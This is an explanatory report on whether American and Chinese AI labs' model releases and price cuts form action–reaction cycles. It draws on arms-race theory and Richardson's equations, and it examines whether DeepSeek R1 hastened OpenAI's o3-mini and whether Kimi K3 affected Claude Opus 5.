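# Action–reaction cycles between US and Chinese AI model releases

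## The labs, their models and how releases and prices work

Since late 2024, American and Chinese companies have released large AI models in quick succession, sometimes within days of one another. Commentators often treat the sequence as cause and effect, as Liu (2026) does for the price changes of summer 2026 in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. It is hard to establish whether a given release or price cut was a response to a rival, and the answer often depends on practical details, such as which day counts as the release and what a customer pays in the end.

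A lab is a company that trains its own large AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

### The labs and how they earn money

The main American labs are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Among the Chinese labs, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and ByteDance (the Doubao assistant) are large internet groups with other businesses. Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM), which also trades as Z.ai, and MiniMax are younger companies that depend on their models. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with initial funding from his hedge fund, High-Flyer.

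OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed and sell access to them. Consumers pay a monthly subscription, and software developers pay for the amount they use through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. Google and Meta can also fund their models with advertising revenue.

Chinese labs' income comes from more varied sources. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* describes a market of cloud platforms, project contracts and free or cheap consumer products that relies less on subscriptions. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, the Wallstreetcn reporter 张 lists five sources of revenue: consumer apps, API sales, custom systems for companies and government bodies, licence fees, and indirect gains to a parent company's other businesses. Consumer apps have many users but make little profit. In the first nine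 months of 2025, MiniMax's apps averaged about 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million paid, and had a gross margin of 4.7 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI earn far more than the Chinese labs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, gives annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The Chinese figures are $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. These figures are rough. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts DeepSeek at only $500 million, and the ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover sales of model access rather than all their AI revenue.

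The labs also differ in margins and computing power, which affect how long they can keep prices low. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports estimated gross margins of about 65 percent at Anthropic, 45 percent at DeepSeek, 26 percent at Zhipu and 18 percent at MiniMax. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese firms will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, against roughly $800 billion of data center investment in the United States.

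### Reasoning models, open weights and distillation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps improve results on mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems, but they also consist of tokens, so each answer takes longer and costs more to produce. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model to become widely available.

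Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that store what it has learned. A lab that releases open weights publishes these parameters so that others can run the model on their own machines and adapt it. The lab may keep the training data and code private. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese labs publish weights and charge far less than their foreign competitors. Some American labs also publish weights, though usually for models less capable than their best.

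Open weights limit what a developer can charge, because any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model. For example, on August 26, 2026, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts. A day later, 12 other companies were serving it. By September 15 there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on the site had dropped from 88 percent to 22 percent. 张 cites an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

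In distillation, a lab sends many questions to a stronger model and trains another model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model is contentious, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way from American models.

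There are reasons to think that distillation copies some abilities better than others. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, sets out the problem for long tasks. Suppose the copy has a probability ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps. Over T steps, the probability of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

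With ε at 1 percent, the chance of at least one error in a 100-step task is 63 percent. A model that has only imitated correct work has had little practice recovering from its own errors, so one error can spoil the rest of the task. Labs can also hide or summarize the intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. Taboga considers neither obstacle decisive, since distillation may still bring a model close to its teacher on benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers and investors watch.

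### What a customer pays

Labs quote API prices in dollars per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes, normally including its intermediate reasoning). In July 2026 Moonshot charged $3 for input and $15 for output on its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A customer who sent 2 million tokens and received 1 million would have paid:

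- Kimi K3: 2 × $3 + 1 × $15 = $21
- Claude Fable 5: 2 × $10 + 1 × $50 = $70

In January 2025, the same volume would have cost $3.29 on DeepSeek's R1 and $90 on o1-preview. The American model then cost about 27 times as much as the Chinese one, compared with a little over three times as much in the 2026 example.

Such a bill is a fair comparison only if both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs each new model through a fixed set of evaluations, and K3 wrote about 130 million tokens, against a median of about 63 million for other models. At list prices, the bill above would come to $40 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes K3 look 48 percent cheaper. For the full set of evaluations, Taboga reports costs of $2,437 for K3 and $3,443 for Sol, a saving of 29 percent. K3 was also less than half as fast. A lower price per token therefore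 does not necessarily reduce the cost of finished work by the same proportion, and a new model can cost more to use than an older one with the same price per token.

### The stages of a release

A model can reach the public in up to four stages. The lab announces it, gives selected partners or testers a limited preview, makes it generally available, and sometimes publishes the weights. The release date is the day the model becomes generally available. Several stages often fall on the same day, as they did with DeepSeek R1 on January 20, 2025.

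When a model's announcement and release fall on different dates, the order of events can depend on which date is used. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, according to Epoch AI's model data. R1 came out between those dates, so o3 comes before R1 if dated by its announcement and 86 days after R1 if dated by its release. Some later gaps are shorter. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026 and everyone else access on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27.

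A release can also go largely unnoticed at first. Stock prices barely responded to R1 on the day it was released. Most of the movement came between January 24 and 27, after outside analyses and figures on the model's popularity had circulated.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The usual way to measure the lag is to combine many benchmarks into one score, then look up when an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has now.

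Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one such combined score. On this index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

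Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller. Artificial Analysis scored it at 57 on its index, third overall, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days after the release, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (reported in Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The most recent figure, from December 3, 2026, is larger and puts Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

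Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Of 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 did much worse on hacking tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Because a lab chooses which of its own results to publish, the government tests are the better guide to cyber skills, the only area they covered.

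The measured gap also depends on timing. It is smallest just after a Chinese release and widens with the next American one, so Fedasiuk's "weeks" and Epoch's long-run average can both be accurate. Some studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing Chinese models with American ones, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. CAISI's comparison includes only publicly released models, so it leaves out any that labs have trained but not released.

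Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages are differences in score, and they sound smaller than the equivalent lag in time. For instance, Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index, which is about 5 percent of the leading models' scores of near 158.

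Small differences between models deserve little weight on any of these measures. CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. But Epoch's index scores it at 145.1, plus or minus about two points, which is slightly below a Qwen model from July 2025.

### Main releases and price changes, September 2024 to December 2026

Prices are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

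| Date | Lab | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | Release at $15 / $60 |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI | o3 | Announcement; release on April 16, 2025 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Release with open weights at $0.55 / $2.19 |
| January 31, 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | Release |
| August 5, 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Release with open weights |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Release |
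| November 6, 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Release with open weights |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Release |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.2 | Release |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Release |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Release with open weights |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Release |
| July 16, 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Release at $3 / $15; weights on July 27 |
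| July 2026, a few days after K3 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Release |
| By August 30, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | Price cuts of 80 and 20 percent announced |
| By August 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Planned price rise dropped |
| September 30, 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Preview for partners; release on October 13 |
| By December 3, 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Available with open weights |

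## What counts as an action–reaction cycle

The idea of an action–reaction cycle comes from the study of arms races, in which two hostile powers build up their forces over a long period, each partly because the other does. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later blamed the war on the arms build-up, writing that arms on one side made arms on the other unavoidable. Researchers have since tried to test this common-sense account, with mixed success. Their difficulties are relevant to AI releases, where it is just as easy to assume that one move caused another because it came first.

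### McNamara's speech of 1967

US defense secretary Robert McNamara popularized the term on September 18, 1967, in a speech to editors and publishers of the news agency United Press International. He argued that American and Soviet nuclear plans influenced each other regardless of what either side intended: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." Michael Krepon quotes the passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

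McNamara's main example was missile defense. He expected the Soviet Union to answer a heavy American defense system with enough new offensive missiles to cancel the system's advantage, according to a press release on the speech (U.S. Department of Defense, *18 September 1967*, 1967). Both countries would then have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

Cautious planning makes this worse. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" about the enemy. If both sides plan this way, each prepares for a larger force than the other has, and the other must then plan against those preparations. McNamara also said that "realistically potential actions" set off responses, so a country can respond to a weapon that its rival has not yet built.

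McNamara's speech also gave a second explanation, which doesn't depend on a rival. He described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons. Once a system works, many groups press the government to buy more than it needs. His own announcement that day was arguably an example, because he argued against heavy missile defenses and then endorsed a limited system, ostensibly to protect against China. Krepon refers readers to an essay by Morton Halperin on bureaucratic and domestic politics in the Johnson administration to explain the contradiction.

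### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, had put the idea into mathematics long before McNamara's speech. He began the work while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model has two equations, one for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first country's level of arms, y is the second country's, and t is time. The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are the speeds at which those levels change. The other symbols are constants:

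- k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
- a and b measure "fatigue", the braking effect of the cost of a country's own arms.
- g and h measure grievance, a constant pressure to arm that does not depend on the rival's arsenal. They are negative if a country feels goodwill toward the other.

The race can stop only where both speeds are zero. Setting them to zero and solving gives

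x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl).

The countries move toward this point if ab > kl and away from it if ab < kl. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The level at which the second country's equation balances then rises by l/b, which in turn raises the first country's balance level by (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab. If ab > kl, this is less than one unit, so each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race settles. If ab < kl, each round is larger than the last and the race escalates without limit.

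Suppose a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. If k = l = 0.5, ab is 1 and kl is 0.25, so the race settles with both countries at 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. If k = l = 1.2, kl is 1.44 and the formula gives −5. Two countries that start with no arms and a grievance never approach that level, because their arsenals grow without limit. The table shows the level each country reaches when starting from zero, including a case in which neither responds to the other.

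| Time | No response (k = l = 0) | Weak response (k = l = 0.5) | Strong response (k = l = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.84 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 268 |

Because each country has a grievance, both would arm to a level of 1 even if neither responded to the other. In the weak case, their reactions to each other therefore account for only half of the final level of 2. An observer who saw both arsenals rise together and attributed the whole increase to action and reaction would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

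Richardson also considered countries that respond to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the size of the rival's. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, shows that this kind of race always settles. The same distinction applies to prices. Two labs that only match each other's prices will soon stop cutting them, but if each insists on being cheaper, they can continue until one can no longer afford it.

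### How well the theory fits the record

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined defense budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. For simplicity, he assumed the two alliances had the same constants, which let him add the equations together. He plotted the yearly increase in total spending against the total, and the points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. In his model the slope equals k − a, and a positive slope means a runaway race.

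The fit is impressive, but it rests on four points and does not show that the alliances were reacting to each other. Total spending would follow the same kind of line if each alliance had increased its spending at a steady percentage rate for its own reasons. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) describes this as an identification problem, because quite different processes can produce the same data. Spending on both sides can also grow because of a military industry within each country, or because both countries are responding to a third.

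Later statistical work has found only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type, according to most surveys. Results depended on how researchers measured arms, how long they assumed a response should take and what else they controlled for. Smith warns that a researcher can keep changing these choices until the data confirm what he or she already believed. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed some sign of a steady action–reaction process, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

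The best-known attack on the theory came from Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist. In a two-part article for *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he argued that the history of US–Soviet competition did not fit it. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) summarizes that work and reprints a longer essay from 1976. Wohlstetter complained that people who spoke of an arms race rarely said which arms they meant (budgets, missiles, warheads or explosive power) or how fast the numbers had to rise to count as a race. He accepted that one side's weapons affect the other's plans, but he objected to the much stronger claim that exaggerated fears had locked both countries into an accelerating spiral.

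Wohlstetter checked that claim in two ways. If fear drove the spiral, American officials should have overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defense secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two of them, and even the top of the range reached the true figure only nine times. The forecasts of missile silos also got worse over the period.

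American spending was falling when it should have been rising too. The strategic weapons budget fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, in constant prices. By 1972, the total explosive power of the American stockpile had fallen to about 40% of its peak. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, later summed up the Soviet side of the pattern: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

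These figures are strong evidence against a spiral on the American side, but weaker evidence against any reaction at all. Under Richardson's equations, a country that begins with far more arms than it wants to pay for will cut back even while it responds to its rival. In the first worked example, if one country starts at 4 and the other at 1, the first country's arms at first fall at a rate of 2.5 while the second's rise at a rate of 2, and both head toward 2. A declining American arsenal and a growing Soviet one could therefore fit the model.

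That flexibility is a problem, because a theory that fits both rising and falling arsenals is hard to refute. Wohlstetter wrote that action–reaction language was "vague enough to rationalize events after the fact", and Smith makes much the same criticism of the equations. Krepon still thinks the phenomenon was real, and argues in his Arms Control Wonk article that it was especially pronounced in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when missile defenses and multiple-warhead missiles were maturing. He says the two sides often responded to each other, but on different schedules and with different weapons.

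The dispute was also about blame. NIPP (2021), an American defense policy institute whose study builds on Wohlstetter's work, says critics used the action–reaction narrative to hold the United States responsible for Soviet weapons programs. Who seems to have started a cycle depends on where the account begins, and an account of AI releases can likewise begin with either country's model.

### Rival explanations

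Scholars of arms races generally compare three explanations for why a country acquires weapons. It may be responding to a rival. It may be responding to domestic pressures, such as arms manufacturers looking for orders or military services competing for money. Or advances in technology may make a new weapon possible for everyone at about the same time. McNamara's speech combined the first two explanations. Some researchers have rejected the first. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who studied how individual weapons systems came about and concluded that the action–reaction scheme was "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

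All three have counterparts in AI. An American lab might cut its prices because a Chinese lab has released a cheaper model, because another American lab is taking its customers, or because new chips have made its own model cheaper to run. These explanations can all be true at once, so it is more useful to ask how much of the price cut each one accounts for.

Since the late 1970s, economists have modeled research and development as a patent race, in which the first firm to finish takes most of the reward. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this approach to AI labs. In such a race, a firm's response to a rival's progress depends on how far behind it is. A firm that is close behind may spend more to catch up, while one that has fallen far behind may decide that the prize is no longer worth pursuing.

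This is a useful correction to Richardson's arms-race model, in which countries always arm more when their rival does. A lab that sees a strong Chinese model might release its own sooner, hold it back for further training so that it does not come second in the comparisons, or move into a different market. All three are responses, but only the earlier release looks like a race.

### Reactions and their counterfactuals

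A reaction is a change in the date, price or openness of a lab's AI release that would not have occurred without a rival's release. Its size is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done otherwise.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on June 20 at $10 per million tokens. A rival releases a cheaper model on June 1, and the lab responds by releasing its own on June 10 at $8. Only the earlier date and the lower price count as the reaction, because the lab had already trained the model and was about to sell it. The same is true of nearly every release that follows a rival's within a few weeks, since training and testing a large model takes months.

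The counterfactual is also what separates a real reaction from things that resemble one. Imagine that a Chinese lab releases a cheap model on Monday and an American lab halves its prices on Thursday. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The Chinese release was a trigger. The American lab would have kept its old price, or cut it later or by less, if the Chinese model had not appeared.
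- The two events had a common cause. Cheaper computing or a published research advance had reduced costs for both labs, and each passed on the saving.
- It was a coincidence. The American lab had settled on Thursday weeks earlier for reasons unrelated to China or to falling costs.
- The Chinese release was a pretext. The American lab had already decided on the cut, then cited Chinese competition because that explanation suited it.

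A release is often only partly a reaction to a rival. Falling costs may allow a lab to afford a price cut, and a rival's release may then determine when the lab announces it. The timing would be a reaction even though most of the cut was not. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether the date, price and openness of a release were reactions.

Labs can also respond to a rival's release before it happens, if they learn of it from leaks, previews or the rival's own announcement. McNamara's remark about potential actions covers such responses, but a search limited to what followed a release will miss them.

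### From a reaction to a cycle

A cycle is a chain of reactions that returns to the side that started it. If a Chinese release leads an American lab to cut its prices, that is one reaction. It becomes a cycle only if the American cut then changes what a Chinese lab does.

Richardson's equations show why the return step matters. If the first country responds to the second (k = 0.5), the second ignores the first (l = 0), and the other constants are 1, the first country's arms level settles at 1.5 and the second's at 1. If k is raised to 5, the first country's level settles at 6. Because the product kl is zero whatever the value of k, a one-sided response can be very large but cannot grow without limit.

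Even a complete cycle may fade quickly. With k = l = 0.5, an increase by one side leads, after a full round, to a further increase by that side only a quarter as large. The claim that American and Chinese labs are pushing each other into ever faster releases therefore requires evidence of reactions in both directions and of their strength.

Each link in a cycle needs its own evidence. If there is a 60 percent chance that an American release was a response to a Chinese one, and an independent 60 percent chance that the next Chinese release was a response to the American one, the chance of a full cycle is 36 percent. A timeline of alternating releases can make a cycle look more certain than it is, because readers tend to see each release as a response to the one before it.

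### How often releases coincide by chance

The most common evidence for a reaction is that one release came soon after another. This is weak evidence when both sides release models often. Suppose Chinese labs make 30 notable releases a year, at random times. The average number in any seven-day period is 30 × 7/365, or about 0.58. For random events of this kind, the probability that a period contains none is e raised to minus the average number, where e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one release is therefore

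1 − e^(−30×7/365) ≈ 0.44.

About 44 percent of all dates will have a Chinese release in the preceding seven days, so an American lab that chose its release dates at random would appear to be responding to a Chinese lab that often.

The result depends on how long a delay the observer accepts and on which releases count as notable:

| Days allowed for a response | 10 releases a year | 30 releases a year |
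|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 22% |
| 7 | 17% | 44% |
| 14 | 32% | 68% |
| 30 | 56% | 92% |

If each country releases 30 models a year and a response can come up to a month later, nearly every American release will seem to be a response to a Chinese one, and vice versa. An observer can also produce matches by choosing the window after seeing the dates, or by counting a minor model as notable because something happened soon after it.

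Suppose that, before checking the dates, an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a price cut was a reaction to a Chinese release. Suppose also that every such reaction comes within a week. Finding a Chinese release in the preceding week then raises the probability to about 36 percent, so the observer should still think the cut was probably not a reaction.

Larger samples help somewhat. Of 20 American releases, about nine would fall within a week after a Chinese one by chance alone, and around 14 would have to do so to make chance a poor explanation. Even then, the timing could have a common cause. If labs in both countries favor the same weeks of the year, their releases will cluster without either side responding to the other.

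### Four tests

Better evidence has to come from the details of each case. Four questions are useful. It is best to decide what would count as an answer before looking at the case, because arms race researchers could easily adjust their tests to fit.

A rival's release cannot have caused a decision that a lab had already announced. For example, OpenAI announced o3 before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 does not explain why OpenAI decided to release o3. R1 could still have affected o3's release date or price, which is why a precise earlier commitment is much more informative than a promise of something "in the coming months". The lack of a public plan shows little, because labs usually keep their schedules private.

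The response should also match what the rival offered. If a Chinese lab releases a cheap small model, an American lab might plausibly respond by cutting the price of its own small model, but not of its image generator. The timing must also be feasible, since a lab can change a price in a day but cannot train a frontier model in a week. A response can also differ in kind from what prompted it. Smith gives the historical example of castle design and siege equipment, where each side answered the other with something different. A lab might similarly answer a cheap model with a more capable one. Looser matches are easier to find by accident, so a response of a different kind needs more support from other evidence.

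Insiders' testimony can settle a case, but their motives matter. Executives may prefer to credit a price cut to their own engineering, since admitting that a competitor forced it looks weak. They may have reason to stress Chinese competition instead when speaking to legislators. The best testimony is private, dates from the time of the decision and comes from more than one person. McNamara, for example, publicly warned about the action–reaction phenomenon in 1967, but in a recorded conversation with President Kennedy in December 1962, he had recommended doubling the estimated requirement for strategic forces because he did not want to risk having too few. This suggests general caution more than a response to any particular Soviet weapon.

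Finally, an American lab that cuts prices a week after a Chinese release may be responding to another American lab that cut its own prices the day before. This is the third-country problem from the arms race literature, and it is easy to overlook when a timeline includes only one lab from each side. Comparing labs can help show whether the Chinese release prompted the cuts. If it did, labs that sell models similar to the Chinese one should cut prices more than labs that do not, provided their costs have changed by similar amounts. If both groups cut prices equally, cheaper computing is the likelier explanation.

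## Bringing a release forward

Acceleration is a reaction in the release date, measured as the number of days by which a rival's release leads a lab to bring its own model out earlier. Outsiders can see when the model came out, but not when it would otherwise have done so. The best substitute for that missing date is one that the lab promised before the rival's release, but labs often miss their own deadlines, so the calculation needs a correction:

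acceleration = (promised date − actual date) + expected delay

The expected delay is how late the lab would have been if the rival had released nothing. Suppose a lab promises a model for June 20 and would have slipped to June 27, but a rival's release prompts it to hurry and it meets the original date. The lab has brought the release forward by seven days, even though the model came out on schedule.

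Two American releases are often described as accelerated. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek R1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3. The Anthropic case is much harder to judge because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not publicly promised a release date before the Chinese model came out.

### The case that R1 sped up o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of its o3 reasoning model, on Friday, January 31, 2025. The argument that R1 brought it forward has four premises:

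1. OpenAI decided to bring some releases forward because of DeepSeek.
2. o3-mini was one of them.
3. It came out earlier than OpenAI had planned.
4. It would not have come out so early without R1.

The evidence for the first premise is unusually direct. On January 28, a day after R1 sent technology stocks down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an impressive model for its price and wrote that "we will pull up some releases." BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduces the post. But Altman was writing in public when investors were doubting American labs, and he had good reason to sound combative. He also wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap, which suggests that any changes were limited.

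The second premise is less certain, because Altman did not name a model. BGR guessed that he meant o3. The smaller o3-mini is an obvious candidate, since it came out three days later and competed directly with R1 as a cheap reasoning model. But OpenAI had already told the public to expect o3-mini at about that time. "Pulled up" would be an odd description of a release that was due that week anyway, unless OpenAI had internally planned to release it later than it had announced.

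The main evidence for the third premise is a report in the technology magazine WIRED that the launch was ahead of plan and that staff had worked overtime. The reported early launch is the most important evidence in the case, since acceleration means launching early. The overtime adds little, because people also work late to meet a deadline that has not moved.

If WIRED was right, the fourth premise is plausible. R1 had just matched o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model, on several benchmarks, and Altman had said that DeepSeek would affect OpenAI's schedule. R1's release is the best-documented reason for OpenAI to hurry in those eleven days.

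### The case that o3-mini was on schedule

OpenAI had given a timeframe for o3-mini before R1 came out. When it previewed o3 and o3-mini on December 20, 2024, it said that o3-mini could be available by the end of January, after outside researchers had tested it. On January 17, three days before R1, Altman thanked the external safety testers, said that OpenAI had finalized a version of o3-mini and promised it in "~a couple of weeks". BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* set out this timeline shortly before the launch and predicted a release that Thursday or Friday, or the following week at the latest. OpenAI released the model on January 31, two weeks after Altman's statement.

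R1 therefore cannot be the reason OpenAI finished o3-mini or chose the end of January as its target. OpenAI said the work long predated R1. That is surely true, but the company may still have changed the launch date in the final days.

The promised and actual dates are both January 31, so the first term of the formula is zero and any acceleration must equal the delay that R1 prevented. A prevented delay is also the simplest way to reconcile WIRED's report with the public timeline. OpenAI may have been heading for early February and then worked overtime to keep its original promise.

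Any delay would probably have been short. OpenAI had a final version on January 17 and had begun the release process. If "a couple of weeks" is taken to mean three, the latest date consistent with Altman's post is February 7, which is also the end of the following week in BGR's forecast. The release was therefore brought forward by between zero and about seven days. Seven days is not a strict limit, since a last-minute problem could have delayed the model further, but there is no public evidence of one.

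The expected acceleration is smaller still. Suppose that without R1, OpenAI had an even chance of meeting its January date and would otherwise have been a week late. If R1 made the January date certain, the expected acceleration was 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 days. WIRED's report is a reason to think a delay was more likely than not, but even an 80 percent chance of delay would raise the figure to only 5.6 days.

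DeepSeek released a preview called R1-Lite in November 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o3-mini, so OpenAI could have had a Chinese reasoning model in mind when it chose its end-of-January target. No public evidence shows that it did, and a target set in response to R1-Lite would not be a reaction to R1 itself.

### What else changed around the o3-mini launch

Before R1 came out, OpenAI had committed more firmly to o3-mini's release date than to anything else about the model. It settled, or at least announced, several other details only after R1's release.

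| First public commitment | What OpenAI promised or did | Days from R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2024 | o3-mini around the end of January | 31 before |
| January 23, 2025 | o3-mini for users who do not pay | 3 after |
| January 26 | 100 queries a day for ChatGPT Plus subscribers | 6 after |
| January 31 | 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers | 11 after |
| February 2 | Deep Research | 13 after |
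| February 6 | More detailed display of o3-mini's reasoning | 17 after |

OpenAI's decision to make o3-mini free is more likely to have been a reaction to R1 than its choice of release date. DeepSeek offered R1 free in its own app, and OpenAI's offer matched that. On January 17 Altman had said only that o3-mini would be available in ChatGPT and through the API, and six days later he promised it to free users. BGR dates that promise before the stock market fall of January 27, so it cannot have been a response to the panic. If it was a reaction to R1, OpenAI took R1 seriously before most investors did. A small model is also cheap enough to give away, so OpenAI might have made it free anyway.

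Altman announced a limit of 100 queries a day for Plus subscribers on the eve of the market fall, and five days later OpenAI launched the model with a limit of 150. The increase fits the idea of a reaction well, because a company can change a limit in hours and this one rose during the week when attention to DeepSeek was greatest. But it could have other explanations, such as OpenAI learning how much computing power it could spare.

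The strongest evidence concerns OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's intermediate steps, partly to stop competitors from copying them. R1 showed its steps, which Taboga notes was unusual at the time. In a Reddit Q&A on the day o3-mini launched, Altman said that OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version of the reasoning, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI made the change on February 6. The evidence is strong because Altman named both the rival and the decision it influenced, and he had no obvious motive to give a competitor undeserved credit.

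Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is harder to assess. It came out five days after Altman's promise, so it could be one of the releases he meant. But OpenAI had not publicly committed to a date, so the launch date alone doesn't show whether the company brought the release forward, or by how much.

R1 may thus have influenced the terms of the o3-mini launch more than its date. A timeline of release dates alone would show little of this, and it would also omit the API price, which involves a separate comparison with OpenAI's earlier models.

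### The dates of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and released it the same day (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) instead gives July 23 as the date the model entered the European Union market. Anthropic last updated that summary on July 23, so it may have entered an expected date that then moved by a day. Opus 5 therefore came out seven or eight days after K3, and before Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27.

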